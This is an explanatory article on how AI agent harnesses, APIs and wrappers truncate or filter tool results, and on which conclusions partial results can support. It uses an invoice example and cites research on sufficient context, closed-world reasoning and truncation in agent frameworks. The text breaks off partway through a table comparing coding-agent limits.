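# Truncated and partial tool results in AI agents: how they arise, how to detect them and how to respond

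## What a partial tool result is

A partial tool result is a tool's response to an AI agent that contains only some of the data the source has for that request. For example, a file reader might return only the start of a long file, or a billing service might return one page of its records. The call succeeds and every line returned may be accurate, but an answer based on those lines can still be wrong.

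Suppose a company keeps 120 invoices totaling $48,000 in one file, and a user asks an agent for the total. The file-reading tool returns only the first 50 invoices, which total $21,000. An agent that simply adds up what it received will answer $21,000. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) records a real example, in which an agent gave total revenue "across all rows" as $32,000 after a truncated read had returned half of the rows. The correct total was $48,750.

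### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until it finishes a task. The harness is the program around the model that runs its tool calls and controls which text from each result the model receives.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. Software then converts this text into tokens, numbers that each stand for a short piece of text (about four characters on average). The model either answers the user, which ends the loop, or requests a tool call, such as opening the invoice file. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and submits the whole prompt again.

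The tool result is the text that the harness appends, and at that point it is all the model has of the invoice file. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) points out that the harness has by then already turned the tool's output into text and fitted it to a size budget. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main options designers have for long output. The harness can paste the output into the prompt up to a fixed limit, or save it to a file and give the model a pointer or a short preview. Either way, the model may start with only part of the output.

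### Why harnesses limit the size of a result

The most obvious reason is limited space. Every model has a context window, a limit, measured in tokens, on how much text it can take in at once. For Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest current models, Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans* lists a window of 1 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues worked with a geochemistry simulator whose reports run to 846,800 characters. At four characters a token, one such report would fill about a fifth of that window.

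The user pays for a tool result again on every later turn, because the harness resubmits the whole prompt each time. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) defines the prompt at turn *t* as the initial prompt plus all model output and tool results from earlier turns. In a task of *T* turns, the harness therefore sends a result that arrives after turn *j* with each of the *T* − *j* remaining prompts. Providers reduce this cost with a cache, which stores the computation for the unchanged beginning of the prompt and makes it cheaper to reuse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million for cache reads. A result of 100,000 characters, or about 25,000 tokens, then costs 20 cents the first time and half a cent on each later turn. With a hundred later turns, the total is 70 cents, compared with more than $20 without a cache.

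The cost argument for truncating tool results is much weaker than list prices suggest. Kumar and Pandey reconstructed the token flow of 600 published coding runs and found that, with near-ideal caching, 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache. The number of turns explained 84% of the variance in the logarithm of cost, while the average size of a tool result explained 4%. The median result was between 118 and 286 tokens long, depending on the model and harness. Only 0.92% of results contained a truncation marker, but 367 of the 600 runs had at least one.

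Longer inputs can also reduce the quality of the model's work. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* uses the name "context rot" for the loss of accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. When they extended the range from 128,000 tokens to the full million, the combined score fell by 24.3% on average, with drops ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 in its non-reasoning mode. Scores fell most for retrieval and question answering, which an agent needs to find one invoice in a long listing.

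Conflicting information in an input may do more harm than the input's length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) compared inputs of equal length but different content, using five small open models. A single statement that gave a rival value for the item in question multiplied the loss by 9 to 110, while length explained only 2 to 8% of the variance. If this carries over to large models, a size limit helps when it removes confusing material, but a limit that keeps the first 50 rows of a file removes the rest by position, whether or not they are confusing.

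A harness may also cut tool results when the context window has plenty of room. Sehgal and colleagues studied an agent that diagnoses faults from Linux system traces. Its harness applied a fixed limit to each result, regardless of the space left, and cut 3,827 of 11,189 results over 720 runs. The largest prompt in those runs filled 5.75% of the context window.

### The ways a result can be partial

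Truncation means cutting a result at a size limit, regardless of what the cut part contains. In the invoice case, 50 rows arrive and 70 do not. If the file is in date order, keeping the beginning loses the newest invoices, and keeping the end loses the oldest. The surviving rows are therefore not a random sample. Sehgal and colleagues could measure this bias because their tool always listed its data in the same order. Among calls with truncated results, one list reached the model in 4.7% of calls, while another list from the same results reached it in 99.3%.

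A paginated result can contain the same 50 rows as a truncated one. Suppose a billing service has 120 invoices and returns them in pages of 50, each of which the agent must request. After the first page, the other 70 invoices are still available, usually through a page number or a link to the next page, whereas a truncated result may come with no built-in way to get the rest.

A search tool returns snippets, which are short extracts it selects to represent a longer document. A search of the invoice file for "large orders" might return six rows from across the file, picked for how well they match the query. The missing rows are spread through the file, so there is no single point where the result stops and the missing part begins.

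Filtering removes rows or fields by a rule. Suppose the billing tool lists only paid invoices unless the caller asks for more. The list is partial if the user wanted the total of all invoices, but it would be complete if the user had asked for paid invoices. A filter can also remove a column and leave all 120 rows in place. Without the due dates, the agent can still add up the invoices but cannot tell which are overdue. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports a similar case from an audit of scientific tools. The adapter code between the agent and BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, drops the identifiers needed to look up the same genome elsewhere. Missing data or fields was the most frequent issue in the audit, with 38 occurrences across 91 confirmed failures. The researchers already suspected the faults they tested, so these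 counts don't give a general failure rate.

A summary replaces the rows with a shorter description, for instance "120 invoices from March to June, mostly between $300 and $500". Summaries are common where one agent hands work to others. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes sub-agents that may each use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return a summary of often just 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Whether the receiving agent can determine the invoice total depends on what the sub-agent included.

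Finally, a result can arrive complete and later be removed from the prompt. Suppose an agent reads all 120 invoices early in a long task. When the prompt approaches its limit, the harness may compact it by replacing the conversation so far with a summary, or by clearing only old tool results, which Anthropic considers one of the safest forms of compaction. If the user then asks how many invoices were above $500, the agent has only what remains in its notes or the summary, even though the log of the original call shows a complete result.

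These forms also combine. A harness may truncate one page of an already filtered list.

### Wrong, stale and empty results

Other faulty results can look much like partial ones but need a different remedy. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of unusable tool results that treats truncated, stale, empty, corrupted and redacted results as separate types. Kaynar and colleagues also distinguish "partial success" from denied permissions, malformed output and missing resources. In the invoice example, the boundaries are mostly clear, though each has a case that is hard to classify.

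A wrong result contains a value that differs from the source, such as $4,200 for an invoice that the file lists at $420. The 50 rows in the main example are all correct, so that result is partial but not wrong. But truncation can produce a wrong value. If the harness cuts by characters and the limit falls after the first two digits of 1350 in row 51, the result ends with an invoice for $13. Fetching the rest of the row corrects the value.

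A stale result was correct at an earlier time. If the tool returns yesterday's copy of the file, with 118 invoices, and two more came in this morning, the result is partial because it is stale. Asking for the next page would not retrieve the missing two rows, since the tool has to read the current file. If the company had only corrected an amount this morning, the copy would be stale but would not lack any rows.

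An empty result may be complete and correct, for example when the user asks about a customer who never bought anything. It is partial if the tool searched only part of the source. A tool that searches only the first 50 rows for a customer will return "no matches" if that customer's invoice is in row 90. Sehgal and colleagues describe a related problem in an agent that split its investigations among 554 workers. 98 of them passed nothing on to the stage that wrote the verdict, where a missing report looks like a report that nothing was found.

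### Marked and unmarked results

A partial result is marked if it contains a statement that something is missing, and unmarked if it looks complete. The file tool might return the 50 invoices like this, with the bracketed line standing for 47 ordinary rows:

```
invoice,date,amount
001,2026-03-02,410
002,2026-03-02,385
[rows 003 to 049]
050,2026-04-17,440
```

Or it might return them like this:

```
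invoice,date,amount
001,2026-03-02,410
002,2026-03-02,385
[rows 003 to 049]
050,2026-04-17,440
50 of 120 rows shown
```

Vercel's *Tool Output Design*, a lesson for programmers who build their own harness, recommends marking truncated results with a notice such as "(N total, showing first 50)". It rates silent truncation as worse than no truncation, because the model then acts on incomplete data as if it were complete.

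Markers of a partial result differ in how much information they give. "50 of 120 rows shown" gives the size of the gap. Another notice in the same lesson, "truncated, showing last 5000 chars", shows that text is missing but not how much. Some markers also include advice on how to get the rest, such as narrowing the search. Kumar and Pandey counted 518 truncation markers, of which 468 included such advice and 50 did not.

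Sethi and colleagues draw a similar distinction between signalled failures, where the tool returns the status "error", and unsignalled failures, where it returns "ok" with nothing usable. A marked partial result is neither, since the call succeeded, the data are usable and a note records the gap. The truncated results that Sethi and colleagues describe also stop before the value the user asked for, so the gap is visible in the data. By contrast, an agent could add up the 50 invoices without seeing from the data that any were missing.

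Singh and colleagues' term "silent failure" is closer to an unmarked partial result. It refers to a call that appears to succeed but returns incomplete or otherwise insufficient information without adequate disclosure. In their example, a service returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent reports them as "the records". The term is broader, though, because it also covers complete results whose meaning was not conveyed to the agent, such as a score that it misreads.

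A marked result can also become unmarked when the harness compacts the conversation. For example, the summary might keep "the invoices total $21,000" but omit the line about 50 of 120 rows.

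## Which conclusions a partial result can support

A tool result is complete if it contains everything the source has for the request, and sufficient if it contains enough to answer the question. A result can have either property without the other. For example, an agent can answer some questions correctly from 50 of 120 invoices but can't answer others even with all 120.

Suppose the invoice file also has a payment status column, and four of the first 50 invoices are unpaid. If the user asks whether any invoice is unpaid, one of those four rows is enough to answer "yes", whatever the missing 70 rows contain. The same 50 rows aren't enough to calculate the total, because the missing invoices count towards it.

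### Monotone questions

A question is monotonic if an answer found in part of the data stays an answer when more data arrives. *Keeping CALM* (2019), a paper about programs that run on many machines at once, defines a program *P* as monotonic if, for any input sets *S* and *T* with *S* ⊆ *T*, *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*). Here *S* could be the 50 visible rows, *T* all 120 rows, and *P* the request "list the unpaid invoices". *P*(*S*) contains four invoices, and *P*(*T*) contains the same four plus any unpaid ones further down. The paper calls monotonic programs "safe" when information is missing, since each machine can report what it has found without waiting for the others.

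When a query is monotonic, missing rows can't invalidate the answers the agent has found, but they may contain more. An agent that finds four unpaid invoices in a truncated list can report that those four are unpaid, but not that they are the only ones. For the same reason, a partial result may settle a yes-or-no question in only one direction. An unpaid invoice in row 12 shows that the answer to "is any invoice unpaid?" is yes and the answer to "are all invoices paid?" is no. If all 50 visible invoices are paid, the agent can't answer either question without seeing the rest.

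Many questions about a whole file are not monotone. The table compares the answers an agent would calculate from the 50 rows with what it can conclude from them about the full file. In this example, the largest visible invoice is for $980 and no visible row names a customer called Harlow.

| Question | Answer from the 50 rows | What holds for the full file |
|---|---|---|
| Is any invoice unpaid? | Yes | Yes |
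| How many invoices are there? | 50 | At least 50 |
| What is the total? | $21,000 | At least $21,000, if no amount is negative |
| What is the largest invoice? | $980 | At least $980 |
| What is the latest invoice date? | April 17 | April 17 or later |
| What is the average invoice? | $420 | Could be higher or lower |
| Are there no invoices to Harlow? | None | Unknown |

Row 51, the first missing row, is for $1,350, so $980 is already wrong as the largest amount.

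A partial result can be enough if the agent knows how the rows are ordered. If a tool lists the newest invoices first, for example, the top row gives the latest invoice date even when later rows are missing.

### Bounds and estimates

The total changes as rows arrive, but a partial total can still give a lower bound on the full one. *Complete CALM* (2026) gives the definition of monotonicity for ordered values: if *i* ≤ *j*, then *f*(*i*) ≤ *f*(*j*). Adding an invoice with a positive amount can only raise the total, so the full total is at least $21,000. That is enough to answer "did we bill more than $20,000?" but not "did we bill more than $30,000?". The bound fails if the file may contain credit notes, which appear as negative amounts and could bring the full total below $21,000.

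An upper bound on the total requires information that the returned rows don't contain. Suppose the result is marked "50 of 120 rows shown" and the agent knows that the company never issues an invoice above $2,000. The 70 missing invoices can then add at most $140,000, which puts the total between $21,000 and $161,000. The row counts also allow the agent to bound proportions. If four of the 50 invoices shown are unpaid, that is 8%, but the share in the full file could be anywhere from 3.3% (4 of 120) to 61.7% (74 of 120).

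These ranges are wide, but an agent cannot reliably narrow them by extrapolating from the visible rows. The visible invoices average $420, and 120 invoices at that average would total $50,400. That is only 5% above the true total of $48,000, but the agent could not know this from the 50 rows. Standard formulas give a margin of error for a random sample, but truncation keeps rows by their position. If prices rose in May or a large customer left in late April, the visible rows would not show it. In the revenue case that Kaynar and colleagues recorded, doubling the total of the visible half would have given $64,000, which is 31% too high.

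### Concluding that something does not exist

Suppose a user asks whether the company has ever invoiced Harlow. The agent searches the rows it received, finds no match and answers that no such invoice exists. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The search would match any Harlow invoice in the rows it covered.
2. The search matched nothing.
3. Therefore, the rows it covered contain no Harlow invoice.
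4. The rows it covered include every invoice in the file.
5. The file includes every invoice the company has issued.
6. Therefore, the company has never invoiced Harlow.

The search can miss an invoice, for instance if the file lists Harlow only under an account number. Even a perfect search establishes only that the first 50 rows contain no Harlow invoice. To conclude "never", the agent needs to know that the search covered the whole file and that the file contains all of the company's invoices. Because the result was truncated, the search did not cover the whole file. Even if the tool had returned all 120 rows, the file might not contain every invoice, for example if the company keeps last year's elsewhere.

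The short version, "I searched and did not find it, so it does not exist", leaves out both premises about coverage. Database theorists call this reasoning the closed-world assumption. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) defines it as taking a positive fact to be false if the database offers no proof of it. For example, if an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, the system concludes that the flight does not connect them. Under the open-world assumption, the missing entry would leave the matter unknown.

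Another of Reiter's examples has four teachers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and a table with four rows. Teacher *a* teaches students A and B, *b* teaches B, and *c* teaches C. The closed-world answer to "Who does not teach B?" is *c* and *d*. The open-world answer is an empty list, because no row records that a teacher does not teach a student. If a tool cuts off the last row, which records that *a* teaches B, the closed-world answer becomes *a*, *c* and *d*. Restoring the row removes *a* from the answer, which could not happen with a monotone question.

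Reiter thought the assumption was justified in most applications because negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones. An invoice file would be unusable if it also had to list every sale that didn't happen. But leaving out negative facts "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". A truncated result violates that condition even when the source file meets it. In an audit of scientific tools, Singh and colleagues found that a cap on results from EMDB, an archive of electron microscopy data, led to a claim that the results were complete.

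### Complete answers from incomplete databases

An agent can rely on part of its data if it knows that part is complete. Motro (1986), in *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing*, argued that the closed-world assumption is often unrealistic for a whole database and proposed recording which parts are complete. Suppose a music database is known to hold every recording on the CBS label. A search for Beethoven's Ninth Symphony on CBS is then complete, and if it finds nothing, the system can tell the user that no such recording exists. If the database is instead complete for French and German composers, a search for all operas is complete only for operas by those composers.

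The same reasoning works for the 50 invoices. If the agent knows that the file is in date order and the last visible row is from April 17, it has every invoice dated before April 17, though row 51 could be from the same day. It can therefore conclude that Harlow received no invoice in March, but it can't conclude that Harlow never received one.

Levy's *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases* (1996) turned this into a general test, under which an answer is complete exactly when inserting the missing rows could not change it. A new invoice cannot change "yes, at least one is unpaid" to "no", but almost any new invoice changes the total. Levy also distinguished between answers that are complete for the current contents of a database and answers that would be complete for any contents. The 50 rows settle whether any invoice is unpaid because four of them happen to be unpaid. If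 none of them were, the missing rows could still change the answer, so the agent may have to read the rows it has before it can tell whether they are enough.

*Completeness of Queries over SQL Databases* (Nutt and Razniewski, 2012) expresses the idea by comparing an ideal database *D<sup>i</sup>*, which contains all the facts, with the available database *D<sup>a</sup>*. A query *Q* is complete if it gives the same answer on both, so that *Q*(*D<sup>i</sup>*) = *Q*(*D<sup>a</sup>*). In the paper's example, a school database lacks a student called Paul. A request for the names of students in arts classes still returns the right answer, John, because Paul is in a science class, but a request for all students' home towns does not. This kind of completeness is a form of sufficiency because it concerns the answer rather than the amount of data.

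Nutt and Razniewski's work grew out of a school district where each school decided how much to enter in the central database. If a record was missing, the district could not tell whether the fact was false or the school had not submitted it. They note that missing data is hard to detect by inspecting the data itself, so their method relies on separate statements about which parts are complete. An agent that receives 50 rows with no marker showing whether more exist has the same difficulty, and it often has no such statements.

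### Sufficient context in retrieval

Language model researchers have studied sufficiency mainly in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the context. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a rater can apply the definition without knowing the correct answer. The reader may combine stated facts but may not add connections the context doesn't state, so a passage that gives only the birthplace of Bob's mother is insufficient for a question about where Bob was born.

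Joren and colleagues labelled 115 question-context pairs by hand according to whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels. They then used it to label contexts from three sets of factual questions, keeping at most the first 2,000, 6,000 or 10,000 tokens of each context. Raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly changed the share of sufficient contexts, and raising it to 10,000 barely changed it further. These questions usually depend on a few facts, so the result is weak evidence about totals and counts, which depend on every row.

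Joren and colleagues found that the models they tested answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. The researchers think the main reason is that the models already knew many of the answers from training. Some questions also had only two possible answers, which makes a lucky guess likely. A model has no such background knowledge of a company's private invoices, so these rates probably don't carry over to an agent reading a truncated invoice file.

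Retrieved text also made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would discard many correct answers, so Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence rating. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 2–10%.

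These are 2024 models, but later work found similar problems in small open models. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested 12 models that were told to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models with an explicit instruction to abstain. They answered at most 3% of the time when the answer was simply missing, but between 13.6% and 74.3% of the time when the context included a fluent passage supporting a wrong answer.

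An unmarked truncated list is more like Setiawan's misleading passage than like missing evidence, because its 50 rows add up to a definite but wrong total. It also exposes a limit of the sufficient-context definition. A rater can notice that a passage never gives Bob's birthplace, but can't tell that an unmarked list is missing 70 rows. A rater who sees only the question "what is the total?" and the 50 rows can find a plausible answer, $21,000, and would reasonably call the context sufficient. If the line "50 of 120 rows shown" appears below them, the same rows become insufficient.

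### Partly supported answers

Labelling a context only as sufficient or insufficient also hides weaker conclusions that the evidence supports. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studies passages that give a broader answer than the question requires. For example, a question might ask which disease lovastatin treats, where the correct answer is "familial hyperlipidemia" but the passage mentions only "hyperlipidemia". The passage supports the broader answer, just as the 50 invoices support "at least $21,000".

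In a multiple-choice test, three models could pick one of five diseases or say there was not enough information. Their abstention rate was 13.8 percentage points lower when the passage named only the disease family than when it named neither the disease nor its family, and about half of the extra answers were wrong. The test didn't offer the disease family as an answer, so it doesn't show whether the models would have chosen it. In a smaller test without answer options, no model gave the exact disease when the passage named only its family.

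A result can also be enough to answer one part of a request but not another. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only one or two of the parts. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and admit gaps cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

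That instruction would help less with the truncated invoice list, because an agent that adds up 50 rows and reports $21,000 is already answering only from the material it was given. The models in Mohammadi's test still sometimes made a qualified statement absolute, for instance by turning "most programmes require 6.5" into "the score needed is 6.5". An agent makes the same kind of error when it reports "$21,000" instead of "at least $21,000".

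### A rule without its exception

Partial text can be harder to judge than a partial list. Suppose an agent reads a returns policy, and the visible part ends with "Customers may return any item within 30 days." The harness cut the next line, "This does not apply to custom orders." A user asks whether they can return a custom-made desk after a week. Based on the visible sentence, the answer is yes, and nothing in it suggests that the agent needs to read more.

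Applying a rule usually requires the premise that no exception covers the case, which is a claim of absence like the one about Harlow. Questions about rules are therefore usually not monotone, though one sentence often seems to settle them. The agent needs to have seen every place where the policy could state an exception, or to have a reliable statement that there are none.

Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, handle this by separating whether the evidence is sufficient from whether to answer. Their method breaks a question into required facts and rules for combining them. Evidence is sufficient once the facts it states yield an answer under those rules. Extra text can't make evidence insufficient in this narrower sense, because it never removes a stated fact. It can still reverse the decision to answer by revealing an exception or a rival value with at least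 as much support. By this definition, the visible part of the returns policy is sufficient for a "yes", but the agent shouldn't give that answer while a line is missing. The formal definition allows for exceptions, but Zhang and Sun specify none in their two applications, so they don't test this case.

Models may also detect some gaps more easily than others. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites earlier work by Atanasova and colleagues, who removed information from the evidence given to fact-checking models. Whether the models detected that the evidence was now insufficient depended on which information was missing.

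### A complete file without the answer

Finally, suppose the tool returns all 120 invoices and the user asks how much profit the company made on them. The file lists what customers owe but not what the goods cost, so the agent can't calculate the profit from it. An agent that checks only for truncation will miss this problem because the result is complete.

Ambiguity can have the same effect. Joren and colleagues give the example of a text that says Ali lives in Paris and a question that asks which country Ali lives in. The text is insufficient because Paris could be in France or Texas. Similarly, if two customers in the invoice file are named Taylor, a question about how much "Taylor" spent has no single answer. Requesting more rows would not help with either invoice question. The agent needs the company's cost records for the first, and for the second it has to ask the user which Taylor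 they mean.

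## How files, command output, API results and responses are cut short

Invoices can be lost at four points between the billing service and the model. The service may limit how many records it returns at once. The wrapper, the code that turns the agent's tool call into a request to the service and reformats the reply, may drop some records. The agent's own command may select only the first rows, and the harness may then cut the text to fit its limit. The table shows one request passing through all four.

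| Where | What happens | Invoices left |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | The company has issued 120 invoices | 120 |
| Service | Returns at most 100 records per request | 100 |
| Wrapper | Passes on only the paid invoices | 92 |
| Agent's command | Prints the first 50 rows | 50 |
| Harness | Keeps the first 800 characters | 41 |

A truncation notice covers only the cut made by the program that writes it. The harness in this example receives 50 invoices and passes on 41, so its notice would read "41 of 50 rows shown". An agent that then fetched the missing nine would have no sign that another 70 existed. If the harness had room for all 50 rows, it would add no notice and would log the result as complete.

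### Services and wrappers

Programs request data from a service through its API (application programming interface), and most APIs limit the number of records per page. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, asked 14 public research APIs for more records per page than each one allows. Six rejected the request with an error and two returned the larger page. The other six, including GitHub's search and the trial register ClinicalTrials.gov, returned fewer records than requested, with no error and an HTTP status of 200, the standard code for success.

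A silent cap can mislead programs because they often treat a page with fewer results than requested as the last one. If an agent asks for 500 invoices and gets 100, it could reasonably conclude that the company has only 100. The probes were deliberately oversized, so they show how these APIs handle oversized requests but not how often agents send them.

Singh and colleagues audited ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents, for losses at every stage. An AI agent first compared each tool's website, documentation, API and wrapper to suggest possible faults. The researchers then ran queries to test for these faults, and two of them rechecked 198 test cases across 15 tools by hand. Of the 91 confirmed failures, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper, so about 85% happened before the agent received anything.

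In a typical API failure, the API lacks something that the website offers. AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows on its website how likely each peptide is to kill microbes or damage red blood cells, but its API leaves out both figures. In a wrapper failure, the API sends the data and the wrapper drops it. For example, ClinVar, an archive of human genetic variants, marks which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification. The ToolUniverse wrapper omits that mark, so an agent sees the submissions but can't tell which ones counted.

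Most of these cases involve missing fields or features rather than truncated lists. The clearest example of truncation is EMDB, the electron microscopy archive whose capped results led to a claim of completeness. A search returns at most 1,000 of its more than 61,000 entries, or 1.6%. Singh and colleagues call the cap a wrapper fault in one place and an API cap in another, but the agent receives the same 1,000 rows in either case.

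### Requests for part of the data

Agents also request partial results on purpose. A coding agent may run `head -n 51 invoices.csv` to print the header and first 50 rows of an invoice file. This is enough to learn the column names, but the agent may mistakenly use the same output twenty turns later to calculate the total. Only the command shows that the output is partial, and by then the harness may have removed the command from the prompt.

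In SWE-agent, a 2024 research system for fixing software bugs, the agent normally makes narrow requests. Kumar and Pandey explain that the system's tools keep each result short by showing one region of a file, running one test or listing search results. The harness also truncates results, but by default only those above 100,000 characters, about a hundred times the typical size. Most partial views of a file in such a system come from the agent's choice of region, so a count of truncation markers misses them.

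A search can also skip files by default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has two search tools, according to the company's *Tools reference*. Grep searches inside files but skips those that the project has set the version control program Git to ignore. Glob searches file names and includes ignored files. If the invoice file is in an ignored folder, Glob will list it, but a Grep search of the project for "Harlow" will find nothing in it. To search the file, the agent has to give Grep its path.

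Some tools return a different range from the one the agent requests. In *Make the 800-line forced first-read in view_file configurable (or opt-out)*, a user on Google's forum for AI developers reported that a file viewer always returned lines 1 to 800 the first time an agent opened a file, so an agent that asked for lines 80 to 110 got 800 lines. The user objected to the waste, but if the viewer works as described, an agent that asked for lines 900 to 930 would receive none of them.

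### Lines, characters, bytes and tokens

Harnesses measure results in different units, and the unit affects what is kept when a result is cut. In the invoice file, a row such as "001,2026-03-02,410" is 19 characters long, including the line break. The whole file is about 2,300 characters, or roughly 575 tokens.

A limit of 50 lines keeps the header and 49 whole rows. Line limits work well when each line holds one record, but a program can also write all 120 invoices on a single line, as often happens with JSON, a common text format for structured data. A limit of 2,000 lines would not shorten that line, however long it was. A limit on line length would, because it removes the end of each long line. But in a table where the amount comes after the customer's name, it can remove the amounts from the rows with the longest names, while all 120 rows still appear.

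A limit of 1,000 characters keeps about 51 invoices and usually stops in the middle of the next one. A limit of 1,000 bytes does the same for plain English text. In UTF-8, the usual text encoding, an accented letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three. A limit of 30,000 bytes holds about 30,000 characters of English but only 10,000 of Chinese, and it can split a character.

A limit set in tokens matches the model's context window most closely. To count tokens, the harness needs the model's own tokenizer or an estimate, such as one token for every four characters. The estimate is less reliable for columns of digits and identifiers, which usually take more tokens than prose of the same length.

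Lowering a limit has no effect if no result reaches it, and the logs may not show whether one did. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared the deepagents harness's default limit of 100,000 bytes with a limit of 30,000 bytes on 12 programming tasks. Cost and token use barely changed, and an early version of the paper took this as evidence that truncation did not explain the differences between harnesses. But the logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each tool result. The researchers checked 7,989 logged results and could not tell whether the lower limit had cut anything, so they now call the test inconclusive.

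### Which part survives

The simplest rule keeps the beginning of a result. This suits a file with its column names at the top, but it works badly for the output of a long test run, which often ends with the error or a summary of what failed.

Other harnesses keep both ends. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) defines this rule for an output *y* and a limit *B*:

- if |*y*| ≤ *B*, the model gets *y*;
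- if |*y*| > *B*, the model gets *head*(*y*) ‖ *n* ‖ *tail*(*y*).

Here |*y*| is the length of the output and ‖ joins pieces of text. The notice *n* in the middle gives the output's full size and the path of a file with the complete output.

With room for 50 invoices, this rule might keep the first 25 and the last 25. The agent would then have the latest invoice date, which it would miss if the harness kept only the beginning. It still could not calculate the total. In a test log, the agent would see how the run started and ended but might miss the first failure, which often causes the later ones.

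Neither rule takes account of where one record ends and the next begins. Suppose the billing tool returns two paid invoices and one unpaid invoice as JSON:

```
{"paid":[{"id":1,"amount":410},{"id":2,"amount":385}],"unpaid":[{"id":3,"amount":520}]}
```

A harness that keeps the first 50 characters produces this:

```
{"paid":[{"id":1,"amount":410},{"id":2,"amount":38
```

The second invoice is now for $38 instead of $385. The unpaid list is gone, including its name, so the agent can't see that the tool returned one. The text is also no longer valid JSON, so a program parsing it will report an error, but a language model can still read it.

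A record-aware cut avoids the first and last of these problems by removing whole invoices and closing the brackets. It can also keep some records from each list. The result is still partial if the invoices don't all fit.

### A fault-finding agent that lost its evidence

Sehgal and colleagues found damaging truncation in their agent, which diagnoses faults from Linux traces. The agent's harness kept only the first 6,000 characters of each JSON result, which made every truncated result invalid JSON.

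One tool returned two lists of containers, which are isolated environments that each run part of an application. The first list included containers that started a new process during the trace, and containers that were already running appeared only in the second. Truncation nearly always left the first list in the output (99.3% of calls) but rarely the second (4.7%). The agent correctly identified 40 to 55 of 60 faults when the faulty process started during the trace, but 0 to 24 of 60 when the faulty container was already running.

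This does not prove that the cut caused the wrong answers, since faults in running containers may be harder to find. The researchers therefore restored the fixed-length cut in a repaired harness and compared its results with and without the cut. In the main comparison, the faulty process always started during the trace, and each version had 15 runs.

| Harness | Correct diagnoses | Median tool calls | Median computations |
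|---|---|---|---|
| Record-aware cut | 14 of 15 | 53 | 18 |
| Fixed-length cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 32 |
| Fixed-length cut, fields in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 36 |

Sehgal and colleagues had predicted that reversing the fields would lower accuracy, because it removed the faulty process from every listing. But the agent still found the process, which was the most active in the trace and so appeared at the top of every sorted table the agent made. Here the truncation made the agent do more work but did not make its answers worse.

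A less obvious fault gave a different result. In a trace from a real system with 21 containers, the faulty container was already running and was about as active as four similar ones. The listing was 33,370 characters long, and the fixed-length cut kept 30 of the 118 records in the first list and none of the 128 in the second. The agent named the right service in three of six runs with the repaired harness and in none of five with the fixed-length cut. If the cut made no difference to accuracy, all three successes would still fall in the repaired group about 12% of the time, so these runs are weak evidence that it did.

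The researchers also applied both rules to 864 recorded results. The fixed-length cut turned every result above the limit into invalid JSON, while the record-aware cut kept them all valid. Only 2.5% of the calls in this set were affected, compared with 34% in the original evaluation. But the fixed-length cut broke half of the process listings and only 1% of the short summaries. A low overall rate can therefore hide a high rate for tools that return lists, which an agent needs for totals and counts.

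The same study examined the code of seven agent frameworks. Two cut results by position: langchain-core keeps the first 500 characters, and smolagents deletes the middle of any result longer than 20,000. Three don't cut tool output, and one shortens only its own logs. The seventh includes a shell tool that cuts by whole lines and gives a notice.

### Limits in current coding agents

Claude Code applies a different rule to each tool. When the agent reads a whole file that exceeds the token limit, Claude Code returns the first page with a notice labelled "PARTIAL view", which gives the amount received and explains how to read more. If the agent asks for a specific range that is too long, the tool returns an error instead of a shorter range, so the agent can't mistake part of the range for all of it.

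*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces the standing instructions of another coding agent. These instructions give the agent the limits before it calls any tool, and advise it to narrow the search or read the next part when it sees a truncated result. The table compares the two agents' limits.

| Tool | Limit | What the model gets above the limit |
|---|---|---|
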